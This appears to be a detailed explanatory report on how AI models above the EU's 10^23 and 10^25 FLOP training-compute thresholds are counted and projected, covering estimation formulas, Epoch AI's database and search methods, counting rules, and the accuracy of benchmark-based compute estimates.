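# Counting and projecting AI models above the 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP training thresholds

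## What are the 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP thresholds, and what is counted?

Some AI laws sort models by the amount of arithmetic used to train them. This amount, called training compute, is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. In the European Union, a model that produces language, images or video normally falls under the rules for general-purpose AI if its training compute is above 10^23 FLOP (a one followed by 23 zeros). Above 10^25 FLOP, such a model normally also falls under a stricter set of rules for models with "systemic risk".

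The number of models above each cutoff determines how much work the regulator has and how many companies carry the duties. There appears to be no complete public register of these models, so researchers count them from databases. The main one is *Data on AI Models* (2025), which is updated daily by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field. Researchers also project future counts. The two main projections are Kumar and Manning's, which runs to 2028, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which runs to 2030. The counts and projections all depend on estimates of training compute and on what counts as one model.

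### FLOP and orders of magnitude

In these laws, FLOP measures an amount of computation, while the FLOP per second that chip makers advertise measures speed. The two differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour, but people often confuse them because their abbreviations look nearly the same.

The A100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, has a peak speed of roughly 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second. A single A100 at full speed would need about ten and a half years to perform 10^23 FLOP and more than a thousand years for 10^25. Developers shorten this time by running many chips at once. Meta trained Llama 2 70B, a language model it released in 2023, on 1,000 A100s for 1,728 hours (72 days), according to Epoch AI.

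A model at the upper EU cutoff, 10^25 FLOP, took a hundred times as much computation to train as one at the lower cutoff, 10^23 FLOP. Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about eight times the lower cutoff but only about a twelfth of the upper one.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Some developers publish their models' training compute. For the rest, there are two standard formulas for estimating it. Both appear in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission interprets the law.

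The first formula uses the size of the model and the amount of training data:

C = 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model that training sets), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) processed in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, as Epoch AI explains in its notes on estimation. To process one token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much work, or another 4 FLOP.

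The Commission's first worked example is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is three quarters of the 10^23 FLOP threshold. Repeated data counts each time the model trains on it. In another of the Commission's examples, the model made 164 passes over 61 billion tokens of text, so D is about 10 trillion.

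The formula holds for "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many large models instead have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. For those, P has to be the number of parameters used for each token, because using the total would give far too high an answer.

The second formula starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

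N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, meaning the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50%. The European Commission applies this formula to an image generator whose developer reported 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. That is 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds (N × L), and with an assumed utilisation of 50% the sum is:

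(7.2 × 10^8) × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

which the Commission rounds to 10^23.

The assumed 50% utilisation is the weak point. Developers report chip-hours more readily than utilisation, so Epoch AI prefers the first formula when it has the information for both. The two formulas agree well when a developer discloses enough. For Llama 2 70B, Epoch AI gets 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from the hardware and 8.4 × 10^23 from the parameters and tokens, a gap of about 9%. But Llama 2 is one of the best-documented models in the database, so this is close to the best case.

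### What each threshold does in EU law

The two thresholds have different legal standing. The 10^25 threshold is in the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, which entered into force in August 2024. The 10^23 threshold is only in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which do not bind companies or courts, though the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but the Act gives no test for either. The European Commission's indicative criterion is that the model's training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and that the model can generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from a text prompt. A weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP fails the second condition. A speech-transcription model trained with the same compute meets both, but the Commission would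 still exclude it if it only does transcription well. A model below 10^23 FLOP can also qualify if it is unusually general.

According to the European Commission, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

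The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities on a par with the most advanced models, and so carries systemic risk. For this threshold, the law counts "cumulative" compute, a broader sum than the one used for the lower threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-source models are not exempt from these duties. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

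The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Elsewhere the usual threshold is 10^26 FLOP. California, New York and Illinois use it to define a "frontier model", and the Illinois law takes effect in January 2027 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). South Korea uses it as one criterion among several (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*).

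### Where the 10^23 figure came from

One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law) describes models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general, but leaves "large" undefined. The European Commission wanted a single number that a company could check easily. Training compute combines parameters and data, since it is roughly proportional to their product.

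To choose the threshold, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models with roughly a billion parameters (600 million to 3.8 billion). The estimates range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and seven of the eight are at or above 10^23. The largest model, the 3.8-billion-parameter one from the worked example, has the lowest estimate. The smallest, with 600 million parameters, used an estimated 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

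This also means that the match between "a billion parameters" and 10^23 FLOP depends on how much training data is typical at the time. By the first formula, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP only after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Meta used 2 trillion for Llama 2 in 2023. The Commission calls the figure typical "as of the time of writing".

In its April 2025 draft, the Commission took the preliminary view that a model able to generate text or images would typically count as general-purpose above 10^22 FLOP, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). The final guidelines raised this threshold tenfold. A footnote explains that several of the draft's reference models were trained with less than 10^23 FLOP, but academic groups and research non-profits had made them purely for research, and the Commission decided that they did not represent the models the Act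 should cover. The threshold therefore rose because the Commission changed its sample to fit its view of whom the law is for, not because anyone had discovered that generality begins at 10^23.

### Epoch AI's database and its subsets

In late 2026, Epoch AI's database held 3,731 models dating back to 1950. To be included, a model must be reliably documented, involve learning, and have actually been trained. Only 1,429 of the models (38%) had a figure for training compute.

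Epoch AI divides the database into subsets that overlap, so one model can belong to all of them:

| Subset | What puts a model in it | Does the bar move over time? |
|---|---|---|
| All models | A record in the database | No |
| Large-scale | Training compute of 10^23 FLOP or more, known or possible | No |
| Notable | At least one of the notability criteria | In part |
| Frontier | A place among the largest models by training compute at the time of release | Yes |

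The large-scale subset is the closest to a count of models that meet the EU's 10^23 FLOP threshold, but it includes models regardless of what they produce. To count models for the 10^25 FLOP threshold, a researcher has to filter the compute column.

Epoch AI defines the frontier subset by rank at release rather than by a fixed threshold, but its pages give different cutoffs. The overview in *Data on AI Models* uses the top 10 models, while the list of data fields uses the top 5.

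The notable subset needs the most care, because Epoch AI's projection rests on it. In the current criteria from Epoch AI, a model is notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater;
- more than a million monthly users;
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark (a standard test);
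- historical significance of a comparable level;
- equal importance on some other ground, in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

Epoch AI's front page for the database still gives the citation threshold for notable models as 1,000, so comparing two counts of these models requires checking which rule each count is based on.

None of these conditions is directly about compute, and a model can pass 10^23 FLOP without meeting any of them. The cost condition is the most closely related to compute, but a model right at the cutoff would fall far short of it. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 2 70B cost about $1.1 million to train, using roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP. At that price per operation, training a model with 10^23 FLOP would cost less than $150,000, so the model would have to qualify as notable through citations, users or test results. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were likely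 above 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable. A count of notable models is therefore a poor substitute for a count of all models above the lower threshold. It should be more complete near the frontier, where training costs more and new models get more attention.

### What counts as one model

Developers usually train large models in two stages. They first train a base model on a huge amount of data, which takes most of the compute. They then train it further to follow instructions, reason at length or specialise in a task, which is called post-training. Developers can post-train a single base model into dozens of named products.

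In its projection, Epoch AI counts distinct training runs. A newly trained base model adds one to the count, and later versions built on it add nothing. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by post-training its earlier model V3, so V3 and R1 together count as one. OpenAI's GPT-4o also counts as one. Epoch AI's reason is practical: post-trained variants are numerous and hard to track. It concedes that some of them could be significant in their own right, and that a regulator who counts every deployed variant would get a higher number. (The EU has its own rule for when a modified model becomes a new one.)

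The database does not apply this rule automatically. Epoch AI includes the base model's compute in a model's training total, so a post-trained version of a 10^25 model is also recorded as a 10^25 model. Filtering for large values therefore returns the base model and any listed descendants. A separate field, filled in for 709 records, names the base model that a fine-tuned model came from, which allows researchers to remove the duplicates. An empty cell can mean either that there was no base model or that nobody entered one, so this check may miss some duplicates.

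Model families cause an error in the opposite direction. Developers often train several sizes of a model, each in a separate run. Epoch AI prefers to list the version trained with the most compute and adds the others only if they are notable in their own right. With Llama 2's 2 trillion training tokens, any version with more than about 8.3 billion parameters passes 10^23 FLOP. A family can therefore include several runs above the 10^23 threshold while the database lists only the largest.

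Counts also differ in the period they cover. Suppose 20 models cross a threshold in one year and 30 in the next. The number of new models in the second year is 30, and the cumulative count is 50. The annual figure is the better guide to how many new notifications a regulator will receive. The cumulative figure includes every model that ever crossed the line, whether or not anyone still uses it, and it keeps growing even in a year when releases slow down. (The word has nothing to do here with "cumulative" compute in the AI Act, which adds up the stages of one model's training.)

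The EU's duties fall on the provider, the company that puts a model on the market, and apply to each model. A company with five models above 10^25 FLOP is one provider with five notifications to make, so the number of models can rise without more companies coming under supervision. Epoch AI's database names the organisation behind nearly every model, so it can be used to count developers as well as models. Some models have more than one organisation behind them, though, so adding up the totals for each developer counts those models more than once.

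## How are models above the thresholds found, and how many are there?

To count models, Epoch AI's researchers first collect those that might be above a threshold, then estimate each one's training compute from what its developer has published. The search for models above 10^23 FLOP has to be much wider than the search above 10^25, because even a start-up can afford a training run of 10^23 FLOP. At the cloud rental prices of December 2023, such a run cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a run of 10^25 FLOP cost a hundred times as much.

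### The search above 10^23 FLOP

In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) describe Epoch AI's first full search. They started with leaderboards, which rank models by their benchmark scores, because the models with the most training compute tend to score best. On Papers With Code, a website that paired research papers with their software, they checked every model with at least a billion parameters and the top model on every benchmark with more than 100 results. They also found candidates on Stanford University's HELM leaderboard and on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by having users chat with two at once and pick the better answer.

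To find models that never appear on a leaderboard, the researchers searched Hugging Face, a large online repository of downloadable models, for any with more than 100 downloads and at least a billion parameters.

They then searched the web in 15 languages other than English, including Chinese, Hindi, Persian and Hebrew. In each language they searched for three to six keywords about AI and read the first 100 results for each keyword, or 4,500 to 9,000 results in total. The Chinese searches were among the most productive, and searching Baidu for phrases such as "trillion parameter" turned up many large models that Epoch AI had not known about. Searches of the academic literature found nothing that the other methods had missed, which fits with the fact that only 17 of the 81 models the team confirmed had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference.

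The billion-parameter filter made sense in early 2024, but today it would miss the 600-million-parameter model in the European Commission's sample, which took more than 10^23 FLOP to train.

In 2024 Epoch AI automated the foreign-language searches, covering five languages a month and repeating each language every three months. By 2026 it was running an automated Google search every week, and its staff added other models by hand. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent models within days, but others can take months. Any count for the most recent few months is therefore too low.

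### The search above 10^25 FLOP

To find models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, Epoch AI reviewed all recent releases from seven companies known to have enough chips for training at this scale: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It looked more briefly at the other developers in its database.

To find models from less well-known developers, the researchers again used leaderboards. They looked for any model that scored at least as well as the weakest of three models they placed above the threshold: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. For Chinese models they used a lower cutoff and examined every model that scored above models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. They also checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face.

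This wider search mattered because 13 of the 33 models that Epoch AI eventually listed came from developers outside the seven companies, including five from Anthropic.

The leaderboard test becomes less reliable over time, however, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same score with less compute. A growing number of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can therefore match the original GPT-4, and researchers have to exclude them. The test could also miss a model that used more than 10^25 FLOP but was trained badly and scored too low.

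Image and video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared their output with that of models whose compute it knew. Meta's video generator Movie Gen used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 produced better video, and both companies had more than enough computing power, so Epoch AI put both models on the list. Epoch AI found no image, audio, biology or game-playing model above the threshold.

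### Confirmed and unconfirmed models

In the 10^23 dataset, a model is confirmed if enough information is public to estimate its training compute, even if the developer hasn't stated a figure. If that information is missing but the model could plausibly be above the threshold, it goes into a separate table of unconfirmed models.

Rahman and colleagues filled that table by elimination. They started with every model in the database from 2022 or later whose compute was unknown, then removed those with fewer than 3 billion parameters or fewer than 10 billion data points, along with models fine-tuned from other models. These minimums are loose. If the data points are tokens, a model that just meets both would need only about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP for one pass over its data, more than 500 times below the 10^23 threshold. The selection therefore depended mainly on the next step, in which the researchers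 inspected the remaining models one by one and ruled out those whose hardware or abilities suggested a smaller training run.

Unlike the 10^23 dataset, the 10^25 list mixes models with good evidence and models with very little. Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no FLOP figure and would have been classed as unconfirmed under the rules of the 10^23 dataset.

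Even estimates labelled high-precision can be uncertain. ByteDance's Doubao-pro has that label, and Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP by the usual method of multiplying parameters by training data. But *Compute-intensive models*, an early-2025 view of Epoch AI's table, labels that figure "speculative", along with the parameter count and the amount of data behind it. Many other entries are based on benchmark scores, a method with its own problems.

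### Models that no search finds

Some companies reveal almost nothing about the AI in their products. Rahman and colleagues give the security products Darktrace and McAfee as typical examples. In other cases, it is unclear whether a product has its own model. When they wrote, Salesforce's EinsteinGPT might have run on an OpenAI model or a custom one. ByteDance's Tako chatbot was almost certainly not based on GPT-4, but the researchers could not tell how much compute or data had been used to train it.

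A developer can also train a large model and never announce it, and Epoch AI does not know how many such models exist. Counting the organisations with enough hardware to train them could put a limit on the number, but the researchers left that out of their 2024 search. The counts below therefore include only publicly known models.

### How many models are above 10^23 FLOP?

In the newest count, from late 2026, Epoch AI marks 521 models in its live database as trained, or possibly trained, with at least 10^23 FLOP.

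| Date | Confirmed | Unconfirmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 81 | 86 | 167 |
| October 2024 | 127 | 94 | 221 |
| May 2025 | no split given | no split given | at least 324 |
| March 2026 | no split given | no split given | 491 or 501 |
| Late 2026 | no split given | no split given | 521 |

The October 2024 figures are from Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), which describes all 221 models, even the 94 unconfirmed ones, as having "known compute".

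The totals are not strictly comparable. The May 2025 figure covers models that were "likely" above the threshold, while the 2026 figures include any that may have been. The 2026 figures can also include fine-tuned versions of base models already counted, but the 2024 table of unconfirmed models left those versions out.

The two figures for March 2026 come from *CPSC 573 Final Project* (Malik, 2026), a University of Calgary student report that profiles Epoch AI's downloadable files. The main file marked 501 models as possibly above 10^23 FLOP, while the separate file of large-scale models had 491 rows. Only 483 models appeared in both files. Malik also found 15 duplicate records in the main file. Two counts may therefore differ by ten or so simply because the researchers downloaded different files.

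The number of known models above 10^23 FLOP rose by about 16 a month between October 2024 and March 2026, then by only 20 in total over the following months. This is probably due more to missing compute estimates than to a slowdown in AI development. Over those same months, Epoch AI's whole database grew by 494 models, from 3,237 to 3,731, but the number with a training compute estimate grew by only 50. Some of the new records may also be older or smaller models, so the true number of new models above 10^23 FLOP is unclear.

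Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) charts Epoch AI's data up to August 2026. It counts a model once for each country whose institutions worked on it, so adding up the country totals gives too many models. Rahman and colleagues avoided this in their breakdown of the first 81 models by putting international collaborations in a separate category. They assigned 43 models to the United States, 19 to China, 6 to the United Kingdom, 10 to other countries and 3 to collaborations.

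### Three figures for 2020

Epoch AI has published three different figures for the number of models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020: two, five and 11. The figures of two and 11 are both in the April 2024 report.

Only two new models appeared that year, Google's chatbot Meena and OpenAI's GPT-3. The figure of five, from the October 2024 page, is a running total that also includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the game-playing systems DeepMind published in 2017. These four models leave one unexplained, so by October the researchers had presumably found another model or revised an estimate upwards.

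The 11 is harder to explain, but my best guess from the published numbers is that it is the running total for the end of 2021. Adding the 21 models that Epoch AI counted for 2022 gives 32, which is the October page's total for 2022. The match could be partly luck, since the dataset had changed in the meantime. The 11 cannot be the number of new models in 2020, and it is far above the running total for 2020. Unconfirmed models cannot make up the difference, because the table of those models starts in 2022.

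This difference affects estimates of growth. The April report compares 11 models in 2020 with 81 in 2024, a sevenfold increase. Starting from a running total of four, the increase is twentyfold.

### How many models are above 10^25 FLOP?

Earlier counts were 24 models at the end of 2024 and 30 in April 2025. Epoch AI's list then reached 33. The list was still online in November 2026, but its newest entries, such as Claude Opus 4 and Veo 3, date from May 2025.

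The 33 models come from 12 developers. More than half are from OpenAI (eight), Google (six) and Anthropic (five).

Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP but cannot confidently rule out. For some, the range of plausible estimates crosses the threshold. For others, Epoch AI had too little information to make an estimate, but the model ranked high enough, and its developer had enough computing power, that it might be above the threshold. The video generators Kling and Seedance are in this group. If all 22 were above the threshold, the count would be 55.

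The list does not fully follow Epoch AI's own rule of counting only distinct training runs. Three kinds of entry cause trouble:

- Llama 4 Behemoth was still in training when Epoch AI listed it. Its figure of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP is preliminary, and the database is supposed to include only models that developers have actually trained. (Under EU law, a company may have to notify the Commission before training ends, so a regulator could reasonably count Behemoth.)
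- OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 have separate entries. Epoch AI writes that they were probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, the list counts the same base model three times.
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is a similar case. Epoch AI thinks that it too was probably built on an earlier frontier model, and the list already includes Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Pro.

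Without Behemoth, the list has 32 models, or 29 if o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all share a base model with another entry. There isn't enough public information to determine the right number within that range. The counting rule is easy to apply when a developer discloses its methods, as DeepSeek did for R1, but secrecy can leave a developer with more entries on the list.

No one appears to have published a newer total for 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI has continued to sort individual models by this threshold. Malik found columns named "Estimated over 1e25 FLOP" and "Maybe over 1e25 FLOP" in its March 2026 file of frontier models. But none of the ten short analyses listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from mid-September to early December 2026 updates the count. The list of 33 is therefore best treated as a mid-2025 count, and the number in late 2026 is almost certainly higher.

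### How many models are above 10^26 FLOP?

In October 2024 Epoch AI believed that no model in its dataset had passed 10^26 FLOP. The first was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The only other model above this level in the list of 33 is Claude Opus 4, at an estimated 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That estimate is speculative, and Epoch AI's range is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the model could be above or below 10^26.

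Epoch AI's 2026 summary lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 is missing from the list of 33, another sign that the list is old. Together, these sources name three models above 10^26 FLOP, one of them doubtful. If xAI built Grok 4 on Grok-3, the counting rule would also merge those two.

The count of three is a minimum, and probably a poor guide to the real number. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training run would have grown more than tenfold between February 2025 and November 2026, but the largest known estimate rose by less than a tenth. Growth may have slowed, but the known estimates would also stay nearly flat if information about larger runs were missing, and Epoch AI had already noted in 2025 that frontier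 developers were publishing fewer details about training.

### Why coverage is better near the frontier

According to Epoch AI, at least 324 models were likely above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025. Only 156 of them were notable, and 84 of those had a compute estimate, so Epoch AI's projection used about a quarter of the known models at that level. Epoch AI concludes that the total number of models two or three orders of magnitude below the largest training run could be four or more times the number it projected.

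By March 2026 the overlap had hardly changed. Malik found 157 models in both the large-scale and notable files, although the large-scale file had grown to 491 models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses the notable models for its statistics, warns that the dataset is curated by hand and is not a census.

Coverage is better for the largest models partly because few companies can train them, so researchers can check each one. These models also tend to top the leaderboards, and their cost qualifies them as notable immediately. A smaller model may take years to gain enough citations or users to qualify.

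The cost rule sets the minimum cost for a notable model at 1% of the highest cost in the data. In the March 2026 data, the highest was about $388 million, so the minimum was about $3.9 million. At Llama 2's price per operation, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would cost around $14 million and qualify easily, while one trained with 10^23 FLOP would fall far short.

Researchers usually know that a frontier model exists but often have to guess its compute, because less is disclosed about it. Smaller models are easier to overlook, but many are downloadable and well documented, so their compute is easier to work out. Of the first 81 confirmed models, 38 were downloadable, and 86% of those had used between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP.

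The advantage at 10^25 FLOP will not last if training runs keep growing. In May 2025 the largest known run was about 4,600 times the lower threshold and 46 times the upper one. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, the upper threshold will be as far below it by spring 2028 as the lower one was in May 2025. The cost rule may stop helping sooner. Chip performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the $14 million would fall to roughly $4 million by 2026, barely above the cutoff for a notable model.

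## How is a model classified when its developer does not disclose compute?

Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list for the 10^25 FLOP threshold, only Inflection-2 has a compute figure that Epoch AI took directly from the developer's announcement. For the other 32, researchers relied on other evidence, such as the model's size, the length of the training run, its cost, a remark by an executive or the model's test scores. This evidence ranges from nearly as good as a published figure to close to guesswork.

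### Seven kinds of evidence

The table runs from the strongest evidence to the weakest, with an example of each from the list.

| Evidence | Example | Estimate (FLOP) | Epoch AI's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure published by the developer | Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | High-precision |
| Parameters and training tokens | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | High-precision |
| Hardware and training time | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
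| Training cost | Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Executives' remarks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Benchmark scores | Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Output quality and the developer's resources | Sora, Veo 2 | None | Speculative |

Epoch AI's methods page, *Estimation*, uses benchmarks when there are too few details for either of the two standard formulas. Cost and executives' remarks rank between the formulas and the benchmarks because they inform the hardware formula indirectly. The order of these middle rows is approximate, since a vague remark about cost can be worse evidence than a good set of test scores.

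Even when a developer publishes a compute figure, it may be unclear whether the model exceeds a threshold. Inflection reported 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, which is exactly the EU threshold. The legal presumption applies only above that threshold, so the model's status depends on how the company rounded. Developers also count operations differently. Some count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, so Epoch AI doubles their figures to make them comparable.

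Llama 3.1 405B is much easier to classify. Meta published its parameter count and the amount of training data, and Epoch AI's compute estimate corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. The true compute would have to be almost four times lower than this estimate for the model to fall below 10^25 FLOP.

OpenAI did not publish the number of chips or the training time for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated both from second-hand reports, so both inputs to the hardware formula are uncertain. Hardware estimates can go wrong even when the developer supplies these inputs. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model for a week on a single chip but did not state the number format, which alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

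Epoch AI grades the estimates in its database by how far off they could be. With 90% confidence, the true value lies within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "likely" one and a factor of 31 of a "speculative" one. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate, although the list of 33 labels it low-precision. A factor of 31 either way would put GPT-4 between about 7 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a range too wide to show whether it passed 10^25.

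For Mistral Large, Epoch AI divided the known training cost by the price that Scaleway, a French cloud company, charges for its chips. This gives the chip-hours, which go into the hardware formula. The result depends on whether Mistral paid that price and on what the cost covers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly study of what AI developers disclose, reports that IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million. Of this, $4 million went to data processing, $2 million to trial runs to choose the training settings, $2 million to the main training run and $2 million to post-training. Converting the whole $10 million into training compute would give a figure five times too high for the main run.

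IBM's split is not unusual in this respect. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research computing when they went public, and Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for less than half of that spending at both companies.

Executives' remarks are usually about cost too, but they are less exact. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI estimated from this that training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The low end of that range is only 10% above the 10^25 threshold, so the model's classification depends on how Epoch AI interpreted "a few".

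Epoch AI could estimate the training compute of the video generators Sora and Veo 2 only from the quality of their output and their developers' resources. Quality alone would not have been enough. Epoch AI left out the image generator Recraft V3, which was near the top of the leaderboards in mid-2025, because its developer probably could not afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

A developer's resources are more useful for ruling out models than for confirming that they passed a threshold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that in late 2025 Google DeepMind had the computing power of 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, a million H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours. A company with that much hardware could take almost any model past the threshold, so its resources are weak evidence of which models it did train at that scale.

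### How benchmark imputation works

When a developer of a language model publishes no usable details, Epoch AI estimates the training compute from the model's benchmark scores. This is called benchmark imputation, and it works because models trained with more compute tend to score higher. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks, both for models with known compute and for the models in question. Examples are MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.
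2. For each benchmark, fit a curve that relates the scores of the known models to the logarithm of their training compute.
3. For each benchmark, find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model in question.
4. Take the median of these results across all the benchmarks.

The curve is a sigmoid, which is shaped like a stretched S. Scores are low and nearly flat for small amounts of compute, rise steeply in the middle and level off near the maximum. The simplest version is:

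s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − b)))

Here s is the score as a fraction of the maximum, x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, b is the value of x at which models score 50%, and a sets how steep the curve is. Solving for x gives the formula for the third step:

x = b + (1/a) × ln(s / (1 − s))

If a were 2 and b were 24 for some benchmark (invented values), a model that scored 50% would get an estimate of 10^24 FLOP, and one that scored 88% would get about 10^25. The estimates are much less stable near the top of the curve. Going from 50% to 52% raises the estimate by about 10%, but going from 95% to 97% raises it by more than 80%. Once the best models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, a few lucky answers can move a model across the threshold. Taking the median limits how much any one benchmark can distort the final estimate.

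The estimate depends on the choice of known models as much as on the curve. Older models tend to have lower scores for the same compute, so including them would make the curve too low and overestimate the compute of newer models. Epoch AI therefore first fitted a curve to the Llama 3 family alone. It then kept only models that scored on or above that curve, since the models whose compute it wanted to estimate, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were probably more efficient than Llama 3.

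Some of the "known" compute values are themselves estimates. Epoch AI gives Mistral Large as an example of a model with known compute, but its figure was derived from training cost. Any error in that conversion carries over into the curves and then into the estimates for other models. Epoch AI also warns researchers not to use imputed values to study how compute affects scores, because the reasoning would be circular.

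### How accurate are the estimates?

To test the method, Epoch AI left out some models whose compute it knew, fitted the curves to the rest, and then estimated the compute of the models it had left out. In one round, it left out all three sizes in the Llama 3 family together.

| Left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
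| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

On average, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Epoch AI concludes that they are "fairly speculative" but still useful.

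The test is less reassuring at the 10^25 FLOP threshold than the average suggests. Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The middle Llama model used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and its estimate was also above the threshold. These are the only two models in the table between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and the method misclassified both. It made no such mistakes at 10^23 FLOP, because even the lowest estimate was more than three times that threshold.

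Five of the seven estimates were too high. With so few models this could be chance, but if the method does tend to overestimate, imputation adds more models to the count than it removes. The estimates also depend on which models remain in the fit. Epoch AI's estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP when only that model was left out, and 4.6 × 10^25 when the smaller Llama models were also excluded.

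Seven of the estimates on the list of 33 rest mainly on benchmark scores. The lowest of these, for Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are both 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so an error of average size could put either model below the 10^25 threshold. The Claude 3 Opus estimate has some independent support because Epoch AI also describes the model's compute as similar to GPT-4's, but the strength of that support depends on how accurate the GPT-4 estimate is.

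### Reasoning models and newer releases

The method fails for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write out long working before they answer. This working uses extra compute every time someone uses the model and raises its scores, so a curve fitted to ordinary models would overestimate its training compute.

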